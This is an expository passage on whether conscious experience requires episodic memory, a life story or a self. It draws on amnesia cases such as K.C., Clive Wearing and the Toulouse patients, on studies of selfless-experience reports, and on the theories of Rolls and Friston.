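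*Priming of Semantic Autobiographical Knowledge* (Tulving, Schacter and colleagues, 1988) describes K.C. five years after the accident. He had an IQ of 94, followed conversations closely, and could keep a long question in mind for up to a minute or play a hand of bridge. But he could not recall any event from his life. He had forgotten a bar fight that left him with a broken shoulder, and the week in 1979 when a derailed train carrying dangerous chemicals forced 240,000 people near his home to evacuate. He still knew that he had worked for an engineering company, and he could give the colour and make of the truck he had driven there.

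K.C. said that his life was good, although he admitted having memory problems. He used the word "blank" only to describe his mind when he tried to think about his past or future. In a neurological examination he felt pinpricks, cold and light touch, told fine sandpaper from coarse, and distinguished two points on his fingertip only 2 or 3 millimetres apart. He had lost his sense of smell and part of his visual field.

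The accident also changed K.C.'s emotions. *Memory as Social Glue* describes him as thrill-seeking before it and tranquil and reserved afterwards, and Tulving and colleagues noted his apathy and general indifference to his surroundings. His indifference probably came more from the damage to his frontal lobes than from his memory loss, since H.M. worried constantly and other people with severe amnesia weep and rage.

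### Clive Wearing

In March 1985, Clive Wearing, an English musician and musicologist in his mid-forties, developed encephalitis (inflammation of the brain) caused by the herpes virus. The neurologist Oliver Sacks (2007) writes in *The Abyss* that the infection left Wearing with a memory span of only seconds. Soon afterwards his wife, Deborah, found him holding a chocolate in one palm and repeatedly covering it with his other hand. He could feel that it hadn't moved, but each time he lifted his hand he thought he was seeing a new chocolate.

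Wearing also lost most of his past and much of his general knowledge. He did not recall ever hearing of John F. Kennedy. When Sacks asked him to name every composer he could, he named six. But he could still sight-read, play the organ and conduct his old choir. He greeted Deborah with joy whenever she visited, even if she had been away for only a few minutes.

He repeatedly believed that he had just become conscious for the first time. "I haven't heard anything, seen anything, touched anything, smelled anything," he told Deborah. "It's like being dead." In his diary he recorded being "properly awake" at 2.10 p.m., "finally awake" at 2.14 and "completely awake" at 2.35. In another entry he wrote that he had woken at 9.40 "for the first time, despite my previous claims", then crossed it out and wrote a later time. He filled hundreds of pages this way.

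Deborah's explanation was that Wearing had no evidence in his own mind of ever having been awake before. That is part of the answer, but H.M. and K.C. also had little or no such evidence, and they did not conclude that they had just come to life. Another amnesic patient, whom Sacks knew, kept inventing explanations, taking Sacks for a butcher one minute and a customer the next, and was unaware of any problem. Wilson, Baddeley and Kapur (1995), in *Dense amnesia in a professional musician following Herpes simplex virus encephalitis*, concluded that Wearing's belief, which had by then lasted more than nine years, was apparently a delusion and not a consequence of his amnesia. The question was still open in 2008, when Wilson, Kopelman and Kapur listed delusion, impaired consciousness and a coping strategy as possible explanations in the subtitle of *Prominent and persistent loss of self-awareness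 in amnesia*.

By the time Sacks visited in 2005, Wearing was often cheerful. He admired the dome of a church in a print on his wall ("See how it soars—like an angel!") and jumped for joy when he learned that Deborah had written a book. When she showed him its dedication to him, he hugged her. This happened several times within a few minutes, and he was just as delighted each time. Later that day, when he and Sacks became separated from Deborah in a supermarket, he suddenly said, "I'm conscious now," and added that he had not seen a human being for thirty years.

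### The Toulouse patients

Wearing's case seemed unique for decades, until August 2026, when Servais and colleagues described three patients at a hospital in Toulouse who said similar things. All three had autoimmune encephalitis, in which the immune system attacks the brain, and the inflammation had affected each patient's hippocampus and amygdala on both sides.

Patient 1 said he now realised he was in the room but hadn't been aware that he was already there, and that "all my perceptions feel immediate and novel". Patient 2 felt "as if I was here without being here" and, at another point, as though he had woken from a three-minute nap. Patient 3 said, "I feel like I'm re-existing today," and added that she felt as if she hadn't lived for a while. The first two found the feeling strange, but Patient 3, like Wearing, didn't seem to question it.

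The table gives their test results. A score given in standard deviations counts as impaired if it is more than about 1.65 below the average for healthy people.

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | 50, man | 45, man | 54, woman |
| Type of encephalitis | Anti-AK5 antibodies | Anti-Hu antibodies, linked to lung cancer | Anti-GAD antibodies |
| Hippocampus and amygdala | Inflamed on both sides, extending to nearby left frontal cortex and insula | Inflamed on both sides, worse on the right; left hippocampus shrunken | Inflamed on both sides, worse on the right |
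| Time from diagnosis to testing | 116 days | 20 days | 67 days |
| General screening test | 21 out of 30 | 20 out of 30 | 21 out of 30 |
| Knowing the place and the date | 2 out of 5 and 3 out of 5 | 3 out of 5 and 0 out of 5 | 4 out of 5 and 1 out of 5 |
| Recalling words | Below the 1st percentile; testers stopped early | 3 out of 10 on an easier test | 3.8 to 5.0 standard deviations below average |
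| Drawing a complex figure from memory | 4.49 standard deviations below average | 4.49 below | 4.49 below |
| Recognising pictures | 23.5 and 25.5 standard deviations below average | 8 out of 10 on an easier test | 19.3 below |
| Remembering events from their own life | Below the 5th percentile for every period | Not tested | 3.5 to 8.0 standard deviations below average |

These patients' low screening scores could reflect general confusion, but more than half of the points each patient lost were on questions about place and date, which depend heavily on memory. Doctors found no language disorder in the first two, and all three could describe what was happening to them. Their amnesia was still severe when doctors tested them again six to nine months into their illness.

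Servais and colleagues call the phenomenon "Stream of Consciousness Impairment", after William James's description of consciousness as an unbroken stream. They propose four criteria for recognising it. The person repeatedly has a sudden, brief and spontaneous feeling of waking up although they were not asleep. They also have retrograde amnesia for their own life and very severe anterograde amnesia, without a general intellectual decline. The criteria are useful for diagnosis, but because they require severe amnesia, they would exclude anyone with a good memory who had the same feeling. They therefore can't help to show that amnesia causes the feeling.

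Because the patients stayed awake and responsive, Servais and colleagues infer that they had lost a sense of continuity rather than consciousness itself. But the patients might have been right that their awareness had just returned. Some epileptic seizures briefly interrupt awareness, and encephalitis can cause seizures. This is unlikely for the first two patients, since recordings of their brain activity showed no signs of epilepsy and doctors saw no periods of unresponsiveness. It is harder to rule out for Patient 3, whose encephalitis had caused epilepsy.

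Most people with severe amnesia do not report feeling that they have just woken up. Servais and colleagues note that the feeling is not typical of Alzheimer's disease or of Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder caused by a lack of vitamin B1. People with transient global amnesia, who stop forming memories for a few hours, keep asking where they are but do not say that they have just woken up. H.M.'s remark about waking from a dream sounds similar, but it was his stock description of his condition, whereas the Toulouse patients had sudden episodes that puzzled them and that they described in varying words. Servais and colleagues suspect that the feeling requires sudden damage to both sides of a network that extends beyond the hippocampus. The feeling may also be more common than it seems, because doctors rarely ask about it.

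### Sadness without a remembered cause

Wearing and the Toulouse patients had unusual experiences, but people with amnesia also have ordinary ones, such as sadness. In *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010) studied five people with damage to both hippocampi and five healthy people. On one day everyone watched about 20 minutes of sad film scenes, including the funeral in *Steel Magnolias*, and on another day they watched about 20 minutes of funny ones. They rated their feelings before the films, straight afterwards, and twice more over the next half-hour.

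The amnesic patients cried at the sad scenes and laughed at the funny ones. Five to ten minutes later they took a memory test. Medical Xpress (2010) reports that a healthy person remembers about 30 details from films like these, and that one patient remembered none. National Geographic's *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade* reports that the healthy group remembered six to eight times as many details as the patients. Yet all five patients still felt the emotion after the test, and it generally lasted about half an hour. One woman wept for several minutes, recalled no details of the sad films, and stayed sad for well over half an hour.

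The patients' happiness lasted about as long as the healthy group's, and their sadness lasted longer, according to Scientific American's *Happy or sad, emotions persisted beyond remembering an event*. Feinstein suggests that sadness is hard to get over without knowing what caused it. One patient said that when she felt really sad, she had to find out why, and that such feelings "don't go away". The psychologist Merel Kindt pointed out that the researchers could have tested this by telling some patients why they were sad.

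Five people is a small group, but a later study found much the same in people with Alzheimer's disease. Discover reports that four of the patients could not recall any details of the sad films. All four still felt sad after the memory test, and three still felt sad half an hour later.

The patients' ratings are in one way better evidence of feeling than a healthy person's. Someone who remembers a film about a funeral might tick "sad" because that is how people are supposed to feel after such a film. A patient who has forgotten the film can't reason this way. She might infer from her wet cheeks that she is sad, but this wouldn't easily explain why she kept reporting sadness long after she stopped crying. Most likely, she reported sadness because she felt it.

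### The argument from amnesia

K.C. is the best case for an argument like the one about Agnes:

1. K.C. had no episodic memory.
2. K.C. had experiences.
3. So episodic memory is not constitutively necessary for experience.

There is strong evidence that K.C. had no episodic memory of his life. Researchers tested him for almost three decades, took him back to his old homes and schools, and showed him family photographs, but nothing made him relive an event. Gao and colleagues report that he did no better than chance even when he only had to recognise events from his life. H.M. is a weaker example because his stories about his youth may have been episodic memories.

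K.C. had almost no episodic memory, but he described touch and cold without difficulty. If episodic memory were what made sensations conscious, he should have been much less able to report them. Someone who thinks experience requires episodic memory could point to the surviving parts of K.C.'s hippocampi, or to the very limited new learning that Gao and colleagues say might count as episodic. They would then have to hold that memory too weak to help K.C. recognise his own past was enough for him to feel a pinprick.

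Several kinds of evidence support the second premise. K.C. said that he felt the pin, unlike blindsight patients, who say that they see nothing and have to guess. His language and reasoning were good enough for us to believe him. The same is true of H.M. and the patients who watched the films, and their laughter, tears and worry matched what they said. The evidence from the brain is clearest in H.M.'s case. Postle notes that the surgery spared the regions whose activity distinguishes conscious from unconscious states. When researchers measured blood flow in H.M.'s brain, the thalamus and cortex looked normal except where the surgeon had operated.

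If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. The patients who watched the films add to the evidence from surgery that people can have experiences they later can't recall.

These patients kept other kinds of memory. H.M. could count cars for several minutes, K.C. could keep a question in mind, and even Wearing remembered the start of a sentence long enough to finish it. The argument therefore doesn't settle whether experience requires retention or working memory. Some evidence also suggests that damage to the hippocampus affects very short-term memory. Postle cites experiments in which patients had trouble remembering how objects were arranged after only one second. He leaves open whether such patients also have trouble while they are still looking at a scene. If they do, their experience of complicated scenes may be poorer than other people's, but they would still see something.

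They also kept some semantic memory. K.C. still knew facts about himself, so he had lost only part of his autobiographical memory, and his case can't show that experience is possible without any. Wearing and the first Toulouse patient are more relevant because they had lost many of these facts too. The Toulouse patient could not give his own address or his sons' ages. Neither man seemed to feel less as a result, and Wearing's distress was so intense that his wife called it "a never-ending agony". But Wearing knew that he had a wife and had studied at Cambridge, and no patient described here had lost every fact about their own life. These cases make it likely, but don't prove, that experience doesn't require any autobiographical memory.

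All of these people also had normal memory for decades before they became ill, so their cases can't show whether a child has to remember events to become a subject of experience. Testing that requires studying people whose memory never developed normally.

### Wearing's denials

Wearing's own statements seem to contradict the argument. He said sincerely, thousands of times, that he had not been conscious until that moment. If we believe K.C. when he says he can feel a pin, it may seem inconsistent not to believe Wearing.

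But the two men were reporting on different things. K.C. was describing a sensation he was having as he spoke, so he needed to remember at most the last second or two. Wearing was describing what had happened earlier that day, which required the memory that the infection had destroyed. A healthy person who can't remember the past hour can reasonably suspect they were asleep, because healthy people usually remember their waking hours. Wearing found no memory of having been awake, but he would have found none even if he had been conscious, so its absence wasn't evidence either way.

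His diary also shows that his denials can't all be right. At 2.10 he wrote that he was properly awake, and at 2.14 that he was finally awake, which implies that he hadn't been awake four minutes earlier. The entries conflict about whether he was conscious at 2.10, so a sincere statement isn't enough to settle the question. The first entry is much better evidence because he wrote it at the time, when he could tell that he was awake.

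If Wearing really had been regaining consciousness every few minutes, other people should have seen him change from blank or automatic to alert. But he was often in the middle of a conversation or an outing when he reported waking. In a television documentary that Postle describes, he tells Deborah that his eyes have only just started working. They are sitting on a park bench, where she reckons they have been for about ten minutes, and he had used his eyes to walk there. Blindsight shows that people can use their eyes to some extent without experiencing anything, but Wearing's sight was normal whenever anyone asked him what he could see.

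If Wilson, Baddeley and Kapur are right that Wearing was deluded, his denials that he had been awake earlier are even weaker evidence. But a delusion about being conscious might also be a reason to doubt what he said about the present, so the case for experience without episodic memory would be less secure if it depended on him alone. K.C. and H.M. had no such delusion and never said that they had been unconscious. Wearing's claims about the present were also consistent, unlike his claims about the past. He might deny at 2.14 that he had been awake at 2.10, but in each new diary entry he wrote that he was awake now.

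## Life stories and the minimal self

Most people can give a rough account of their lives, including where they grew up, a course they dropped, a marriage and a job. Philosophers call the self in such an account the narrative self, because the story links a person's past, present and expected future. Wearing had few memories left from which to build such a story. Some philosophers think that a person without a life story has no self, and others think that every experience involves a self. Anyone who accepts both claims, using "self" in the same sense, must conclude that such a person has no experiences.

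Having memories is different from having a life story. A woman might vividly remember fifty separate afternoons without ever connecting them. Her brother might relive none of his past and still be able to explain, from letters and family talk, how he became a vet in Leeds.

### What stories are supposed to explain

In a chapter added to his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694, John Locke argued that what makes someone the same person as someone in the past is a consciousness that reaches back to what the earlier person did. Klein and Nichols (2012), in *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity*, give the usual reading, on which memories of past actions are part of what makes a person the same over time. Locke cared about this largely because of reward and punishment, since it seems unjust to punish people for acts they can't remember as their own.

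In 1785 Thomas Reid objected to Locke's account of identity with the example of a boy who is flogged for robbing an orchard, becomes an officer and captures an enemy flag, and ends up a general. The officer remembers the flogging. The general remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. On Locke's view the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, but the general is not the same person as the boy. This is a serious problem for a theory of identity, but it has no bearing on experience, because the flogging hurt the boy whether or not he and the general are the same person.

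Daniel Dennett calls the self a "center of narrative gravity". Engineers use a chair's centre of gravity to predict when the chair will tip over, but no one could find it by taking the chair apart. Dennett thinks the self is a similar abstraction, the character whom all of a person's talk about themselves seems to be about. This is a theory of what selves are, and on its own it doesn't imply that a creature without a story feels nothing.

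Dennett comes close to that conclusion in *Animal Consciousness: What Matters and Why* (1995). He argues that there is something it is like to be a creature only if its mind has a certain organisation, which includes the power to reflect, and that humans acquire this organisation largely from their culture. This claim about experience rests on his wider theory of consciousness, which someone could reject while accepting everything he says about the centre of narrative gravity.

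Marya Schechtman says explicitly that her narrative view concerns persons. In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), she argues that people make themselves persons by understanding their lives as unfolding stories. The story can stay mostly unspoken, but they must be able to explain parts of it when asked, and it must broadly fit the facts. She allows that some individuals have experiences but no such story, and says only that they are not persons in her sense. She also thinks that a story changes what experiences are like, which is plausible. A toothache is probably worse on a long-awaited wedding day than on an idle Tuesday, but the story can only change a toothache that the person has. Schechtman later broadened her account of persons to include infants and people with dementia.

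Galen Strawson doubts that even persons need a story. In *Against Narrativity* (2004) he reports that he has no sense of his life as a narrative and takes little interest in his past. He remembers some of it, but he doesn't feel that the self he is now aware of was there. Schechtman could answer that he would pass her test, since he can explain how he became a philosopher. That seems right, but a test this easy to pass hardly requires living one's life as a story. Whether or not he passes, he clearly has experiences.

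### Storytelling in amnesia

People with severe amnesia can be surprisingly good at telling stories, which makes them a less obvious test of whether experience needs a narrative self than they might seem. In *Narrative construction is intact in episodic amnesia* (2018), Keven, Kurczek and colleagues tested four men with severe episodic amnesia and 11 healthy people. Earlier studies had found that people with amnesia told disjointed stories when they had only a word or a single picture to start from. Keven and colleagues suspected that these people could connect details into a story but lacked the details. So they used a 24-page children's picture book, *Frog, Where Are You?*, with its words covered up. In the book, a boy and his dog search for an escaped pet frog and, after several mishaps, find it with a family of its own. Each participant looked through the pictures and then told the story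 as if to a child.

| | Average of 11 healthy people | D.A. | M.H. | D.G. | S.N. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events told fully and accurately, out of 30 | 19.3 | 17 | 21 | 9 | 7 |
| Relevant information, out of 102 | 65.8 | 80 | 78 | 61 | 47 |
| Events connected to earlier ones, out of 30 | 27.8 | 29 | 26 | 28 | 26 |
| Keeping up the theme of the search, out of 4 | 3.9 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Saying that the frog at the end is the lost one | 10 of 11 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

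As a group, the four men did significantly worse only at keeping up the theme of the search. A comparison with four people could easily miss a real difference, so the individual scores are more informative. D.G. and S.N. left out parts of many events, which Keven and colleagues tentatively attributed to other problems, such as S.N.'s difficulties with planning and self-control. D.A. and M.H. did as well as healthy people on every measure, despite their dense amnesia. D.A. joked that he didn't know whether the boy could "speak frog". S.N. sounded bored and complained that the task was like going back to kindergarten.

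The frog story shows that people can connect events without episodic memory, but nobody in the study had to talk about their own life. Grilli, Wank and Verfaellie (2017), in *The life stories of adults with amnesia*, asked 10 people with amnesia and 20 healthy people to describe their lives, and counted the "chapters" they divided them into. People who became amnesic later in life described as many chapters from before their illness as healthy people did, while those who became amnesic earlier described fewer. Both amnesic groups had trouble with the order of the chapters. For the years since the illness, people with amnesia described fewer chapters with less in them, but they reflected on what the chapters meant to them as much as healthy people did.

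Carl Craver, a philosopher who worked on the frog study and on K.C.'s sense of time, argues in *A Preliminary Case for Amnesic Selves* (2012) that someone who loses episodic memory can still be a self. People such as K.C. still have a character, preferences and values, and they know many facts about themselves. Klein and Nichols add that people with no episodic memories can describe their own personalities accurately. When Tulving asked K.C. which adjectives fitted him, his answers mostly agreed with his mother's, and they described the quieter man he had become since the accident. He had therefore learned about his new personality without remembering any occasion when he had shown it.

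Craver's argument is convincing, but it makes amnesia a weaker test of the narrative requirement. If most amnesic people still have some sort of life story, their experiences can't show that experience is possible without one. D.B., whom Klein and Nichols also discuss, comes closer to lacking one. After a cardiac arrest he could not recall a single event from his life and seemed unaware that he had a past. He could still say what sort of person he was, but a list of traits is hardly a story. In the 1930s the psychiatrist Gustav Störring described an even more extreme case, a man he called "Patient B", who reportedly lost each thought and perception after about a second but still had a sense of himself as a continuing person. Other doctors disputed whether his amnesia was genuine, so his case is weak evidence.

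### A lifelong inability to relive the past

Some people with no brain injury say they have never been able to relive their past. Palombo, Alain and colleagues (2015) described the first three cases in *Severely deficient autobiographical memory (SDAM) in healthy adults*. All three people were middle-aged and leading ordinary lives. A researcher quoted in the University of Toronto's *Living in the third person* said it was as if they had experienced their past in the third person. The comparison describes how the past seems to them now. They may have experienced a birthday party in the first person at the time, but be unable to recover that point of view.

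Conti, Teghil and colleagues (2023), in *Lifelong impairment in episodic re-experiencing*, describe a fourth case, D.R., a 53-year-old woman with a master's degree, a job and satisfying relationships. She can't freely recall particular events from a holiday, even when someone close to her gives her hints, and she feels frustrated when a friend is astonished that she has forgotten a trip they took together. To find a memory, she starts from a period of her life and jumps from one fact to another. The researchers asked her to describe events from five periods and calculated what share of the details concerned the event itself rather than general facts or repetition. Her share was lower than that of seven women of similar age and education, mainly because she gave so many general facts.

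In *Fragments of Self*, Salim, Dickson and Collings (2026) describe a 60-year-old army veteran who had learned most of what he knew about his past from family and friends. He came to the clinic because conflicts with other people had made him worry that he was developing dementia. A brain scan showed what was probably an air-gun pellet below his right eye socket, and he had no memory of how it got there. He scored 95 out of 100 on a test of general mental ability.

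These people bear on the developmental claim, as Jon and H.C. do, because they may never have had a normal ability to relive events. They experience anxiety and frustration, and nothing about them suggests that their present lives feel faint. But their deficit is partial. D.R. did significantly worse than the other women only for events before she was 18, perhaps because she had learned to compensate as an adult. According to The Psychologist, Palombo and colleagues left open whether the condition is one end of the normal range or something distinct. Researchers also met these people as adults and had to take their word that the problem was lifelong. Their cases make it less likely that a child must relive events to become a subject of experience, but they don't rule it out.

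### The minimal self and core consciousness

Philosophers who think that every experience involves a self usually mean something much simpler than a self built from a life story. In a 2000 paper, Shaun Gallagher distinguished this narrative self from the minimal self, the bare sense, within a present experience, that the experience is one's own. Dan Zahavi argues that every experience includes this sense. When you taste coffee, the taste is present to you in a way that it isn't to the person across the table, even if you aren't thinking about yourself. Zahavi regards this "for-me-ness" as part of what it is to have an experience, so on his view the minimal self is constitutively necessary for experience. But it requires no memory of yesterday and no concept of a person. The claim that experience requires a self and the claim that a self requires a life story are therefore about different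 kinds of self, and together they don't imply that people without life stories lack experience.

The neurologist Antonio Damasio made a similar distinction between core and extended consciousness in *The Feeling of What Happens* (1999). Suppose a bus comes round the corner towards you. Your brain represents the bus, and it also represents your body as your muscles tense and your heart speeds up. Damasio proposes that your brain then represents the bus as changing the state of your body, and that you are aware of this relation as a feeling. This is core consciousness, which is confined to the here and now and includes a brief sense of self. Extended consciousness adds autobiographical memory and an expected future.

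Damasio's main example was a man he called David, who had lost much of both temporal lobes to a brain infection. David could not learn new faces or recall particular events from almost any part of his life. But he was alert, talked easily with whoever was in the room, and enjoyed playing checkers. Damasio concluded that David had lost most of his extended consciousness but kept his core consciousness. Damasio found the same in other patients with hippocampal damage, according to an article in Time. He suggests this is because core consciousness evolved earlier and depends on older brain structures, including the brainstem and the cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of each hemisphere.

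David, like K.C., is good evidence that experience can continue with very little autobiographical memory. But he had a core self, so his case is not evidence that experience requires one. Damasio sought that evidence in patients whose core consciousness seemed to fail. One of them, L., lay still and mute for six months after a stroke damaged her cingulate cortex. When she recovered, she could recall no particular experience from that time. She might have felt nothing, or she might have felt things and forgotten them, like the surgical patients who squeezed a hand.

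A later case casts doubt on part of the anatomy. Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues, including Damasio, studied a severely amnesic man with extensive damage to the front of the cingulate cortex on both sides. The damage also reached the insula and the medial prefrontal cortex, two other regions that researchers had thought essential to self-awareness. He still recognised himself and had a sense of controlling his own actions. The minimal self can therefore survive extensive damage to the brain regions that researchers expected it to depend on.

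### Reports of experience without a self

Some people report having had experiences with no sense of self. *Selfless Memories* (Millière and Newen, 2022) quotes several from an online collection of drug reports. One person who had taken psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, described losing all memories, any sense of having a body or being located in space, and even the concept of other conscious beings. Only a timeless dark void remained. Another, who had taken the psychedelic 5-MeO-DMT, wrote, "I was absolutely nothing but a sensory perceiver." A patient with severe depersonalisation, a disorder in which people feel detached from themselves, said that the experience of being a "me" had switched off altogether. Experienced meditators give similar accounts. *Memory and retrospective reports of totally selfless states of consciousness* (Lin, 2021) quotes someone who reported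 "pure awareness" on the fifth day of a silent retreat.

If these reports are accurate, they are counterexamples to the claim that all experience involves self-consciousness. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks that they undermine themselves. If there was no sense of self in the episode, he asks, how can it now be part of your autobiographical memory? Millière and Newen set out the objection in steps:

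1. The reports describe an experience that the speaker had, and say that it involved no self-consciousness.
2. People can accurately remember an experience as their own only if they were self-conscious while they were having it.
3. So nobody could accurately remember, as their own, an experience that involved no self-consciousness.
4. So the reports are at least partly wrong.

The argument leaves open whether selfless experiences occur. It implies only that if they did, nobody could accurately report them afterwards.

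The argument depends mainly on its second step, which has a long history. The sixth-century Buddhist philosopher Dignāga held that when we remember a thing, we also remember perceiving it, so we must have been aware of our perceiving at the time. Chaturvedi, in *Recall the Memory Argument for Inner Awareness*, examines a modern version by Uriah Kriegel and Anna Giustina. In Giustina's example, someone who remembers a car accident remembers the car and the bang, and also how the car looked and how the bang sounded to them. Chaturvedi replies that remembering how the car looked may just be remembering how the world appeared. If so, the witness need only have been aware of the scene at the time, not of their own experience of it. This is a good reply. Even if Dignāga's argument worked, it would show only that people are aware of their experiences, not that they are always aware of themselves.

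Millière and Newen challenge the second step by examining how memory works. They begin with the word "I". If Mary says "When I was meditating, I did not exist", she means that she had no awareness of herself. She can't mean the sentence literally, because she had to exist to meditate. The first "I" refers to the person who had the experience, and Mary can use it afterwards whether or not she could have used it at the time.

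Millière and Newen then draw on the widely held view that people partly reconstruct events when they remember them. The brain retrieves a sparse gist of the event and fills it out with general knowledge, and the person reports the resulting scene. A sense of self can enter this scene in two ways. It may come from the original episode, as when you remember feeling your feet on cold tiles, or remembering may add it, by marking the scene as something that involved you and that you lived through. R.B., whose childhood memories seemed to belong to someone else, shows that this mark can be missing even when the remembered scene includes a self. Millière and Newen propose that the reverse happens with selfless episodes, so that the original experience contained no sense of self and the brain added the mark later. The memory would then be accurate about what the experience was like and whose it was.

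A critic can ask what would prompt the brain to add the mark if nothing in the episode referred to the self. Millière and Newen answer that the brain normally keeps track of whether a scene came from experience or imagination. People can usually remember the effort of imagining a scene, and an experienced scene leaves no such trace. Neighbouring memories also help. The person who took psilocybin remembered losing the sense of self bit by bit, and then objects, time and finally a "me" coming back, so the episode in between could hardly belong to anyone else.

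This reply defeats the objection by describing how someone could accurately remember a selfless experience, but it does not show that anyone has done so. If remembering can add a sense of self to an experience that lacked one, it can also leave one out. A person might have had a faint sense of being somewhere, stored only the void, and sincerely reported that there was no self. Millière and Newen say that sceptics must explain why we should distrust these reports in particular. The psilocybin report gives one reason, because its author had lost "any ability to record and comment" on what was happening. Lin is more cautious than Millière and Newen, and concludes that such a report rests either on something other than genuine memory or on a very unusual kind of remembering.

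The reports may also describe something other than a missing self. Lin discusses Sascha Fink's suggestion that in some of these episodes the sense of self expands to include everything. That would fit the psilocybin report rather well, whose author called the void "everything and one". Fink also suggests that people may have several feelings of self at once and lose only one of them.

Zahavi could accept the reports and deny that they are counterexamples. Someone who was "nothing but a sensory perceiver" had lost a name, a history and a body, but still perceived things from a point of view, which is close to what Zahavi means by a minimal self. How much the disagreement matters depends on what the minimal self includes. If it means only that every experience is someone's, Millière and Newen agree with him, and it isn't a further ability that a being could lack. If it includes a sense of one's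 body, of one's location or of controlling one's actions, the drug and meditation reports are evidence that experience can occur without it. That evidence is weaker because it depends heavily on what people remember afterwards.

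## Imagining and planning the future

K.C. could not picture his future or relive his past. Some theories of consciousness treat looking ahead as more important than remembering. K.C. kept other kinds of looking ahead, so his case could refute these theories only if they require the ability to picture one's own future.

### Kinds of future thought

Suppose you have a dentist's appointment on Thursday. Knowing the date takes only semantic memory, as does knowing the date of the next election. If you picture yourself lying back in the chair with the lamp in your eyes, you are using episodic future thinking, which means imagining a specific event that you might live through. If you booked the appointment because you preferred a little discomfort this week to an infected tooth next year, you were giving weight to a later benefit. If you compare how soon you would get there by bus and on foot,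 you are planning.

Once the drill starts, you also expect its whine to continue, without picturing anything. Husserl called this split-second anticipation protention, the counterpart of retention. If the drill cut out, you would notice a break, even though you had not been thinking about the next half-second.

Imagining the future and planning for it are separable abilities. Someone can vividly imagine a journey they dread without planning it, or plan it from a timetable without picturing any of it.

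Philosophers who follow Husserl hold that protention is a necessary part of all experience. Episodic future thinking is important in the theories of Tulving and Budson's group, but neither makes it a condition of experience. None of these theorists makes experience depend on knowing facts about the future or on valuing later rewards. Planning is central to two other theories, by Edmund Rolls and Karl Friston.

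### Rolls: thoughts that correct a plan

Rolls (2020), in *Neural Computations Underlying Phenomenal Consciousness*, connects experience with correcting multi-step plans. Much behaviour needs no such plan. A driver can steer for a while with her mind on a conversation, and an animal can learn through repeated rewards to turn left at a yellow light. Rolls thinks the brain's habit and reward systems can control such behaviour without any experience.

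These systems are poorly suited to a plan that someone will use only once. Suppose you lend your sister your car so that she can bring your father to your party, but he never arrives. You know that the plan failed but not which step was at fault. Computer scientists call finding that step the credit assignment problem. Trial and error could solve it over hundreds of parties, but you have only one. Instead, you can go back over the plan, guess from what you know of your sister that she forgot, and send a taxi.

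Rolls argues that to do this, you have to hold the steps in working memory, keep track of who was supposed to do what, and think about the thoughts that made up the plan. He calls these thoughts about thoughts "higher-order syntactic thoughts". They are "syntactic" because they combine symbols in a structured way, as sentences do, though they need not be in a spoken language. The symbols must also refer to things in the world that matter to the thinker, such as food and pain.

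Unlike most higher-order theories, this one gives higher-order thoughts a clear use. Rolls claims that having such thoughts would feel like something. He finds it very hard to conceive of a person thinking about her own thoughts in this way and feeling nothing. On his view, sensations and emotions are conscious because the planning system has to take them into account. You can't plan dinner sensibly without knowing how hungry you are. Rolls thinks a system would be very peculiar if it used hunger in conscious planning while the hunger itself stayed unconscious.

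Rolls explains why people need to correct plans better than he explains why they feel anything. We may find it hard to imagine planning without feeling only because we have always been conscious when we planned. Feelings also occur when nobody is correcting a plan. Agnes's hand, for example, hurts before she has thought about what to do. Rolls can answer that her pain is available to the planning system even before the system uses it. But then he has the same problem as Carruthers's 2000 theory, which is to explain how merely being available to a system could make a burn hurt.

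*Consciousness, higher-order thought, and stimulus reinforcement* (2000), a short reply to an earlier version of Rolls's theory, makes the main objection, which is that the theory has implausible consequences for how creatures learn from reward and punishment. Rolls assigns this learning to systems that work without experience, so a rat could learn to avoid a shock without ever feeling pain from it. He accepts that much animal behaviour may be like this. But the most obvious use of pain is to teach a creature what to avoid, and it would be strange if rats learned this without feeling pain, while people felt pain only because they can revise their plans.

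Rolls suggests that the left inferior frontal gyrus, which is involved in grammar, helps produce the correcting thoughts. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, he adds that this region receives signals from a frontal area that represents rewards and punishments. That is weak support, since many theories would predict that information about rewards reaches language areas. People with severe aphasia don't refute him either, since the man Varley studied could run his family's finances and so could presumably still plan.

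Amnesia is compatible with Rolls's theory. He remarks that amnesic people forget what they felt minutes ago, "yet their current state does feel like something". A patient who could not make or revise any plan but still complained of toothache would be evidence against the theory.

### Friston: a model of what one could do

Friston (2018), in *Am I Self-Conscious?*, starts from physics. A drop of oil holds together in water, whereas a drop of ink disperses. Living things also hold together, by returning repeatedly to a small range of states, such as a body temperature of about 37°C. Friston measures how unusual a state is by its "surprise", which is −log p, where p is the state's probability. With logarithms to base 2, a state with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1, and a state with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprise of about 10. Being frozen has a very high surprise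 for a human being, even one who expects to freeze.

Anything that survives must keep its surprise low on average. Friston argues that we can therefore describe it as if it contained a model of its surroundings and used this model to infer what causes the signals it receives. The description fits a virus and even natural selection, but he doesn't think either is conscious. They respond only to how things are now, while a vegan (his example) can also work out what would happen if she acted in different ways. The results of an action come after it, so her model has to extend into the future. Friston calls this extension temporal thickness.

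Suppose you go into a dark kitchen for a glass of water. Your model represents two possible actions, crossing the room in the dark and switching on the light, and predicts what you would see and feel after each. In the dark you might walk into a chair, but with the light on you would soon know where the chairs are. The model then compares how much surprise to expect from each action, which amounts to comparing how uncertain you would be. You choose the action with less expected surprise, so you switch on the light.

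For Friston, consciousness is "nothing more than inference about *my* future". A person's model of the future has to represent the possible actions as their own, so he concludes that consciousness always involves self-consciousness. He also suggests that people lose consciousness when their models cover as little of the future as a virus's. This would explain why an unconscious patient responds to a pinch only by reflex.

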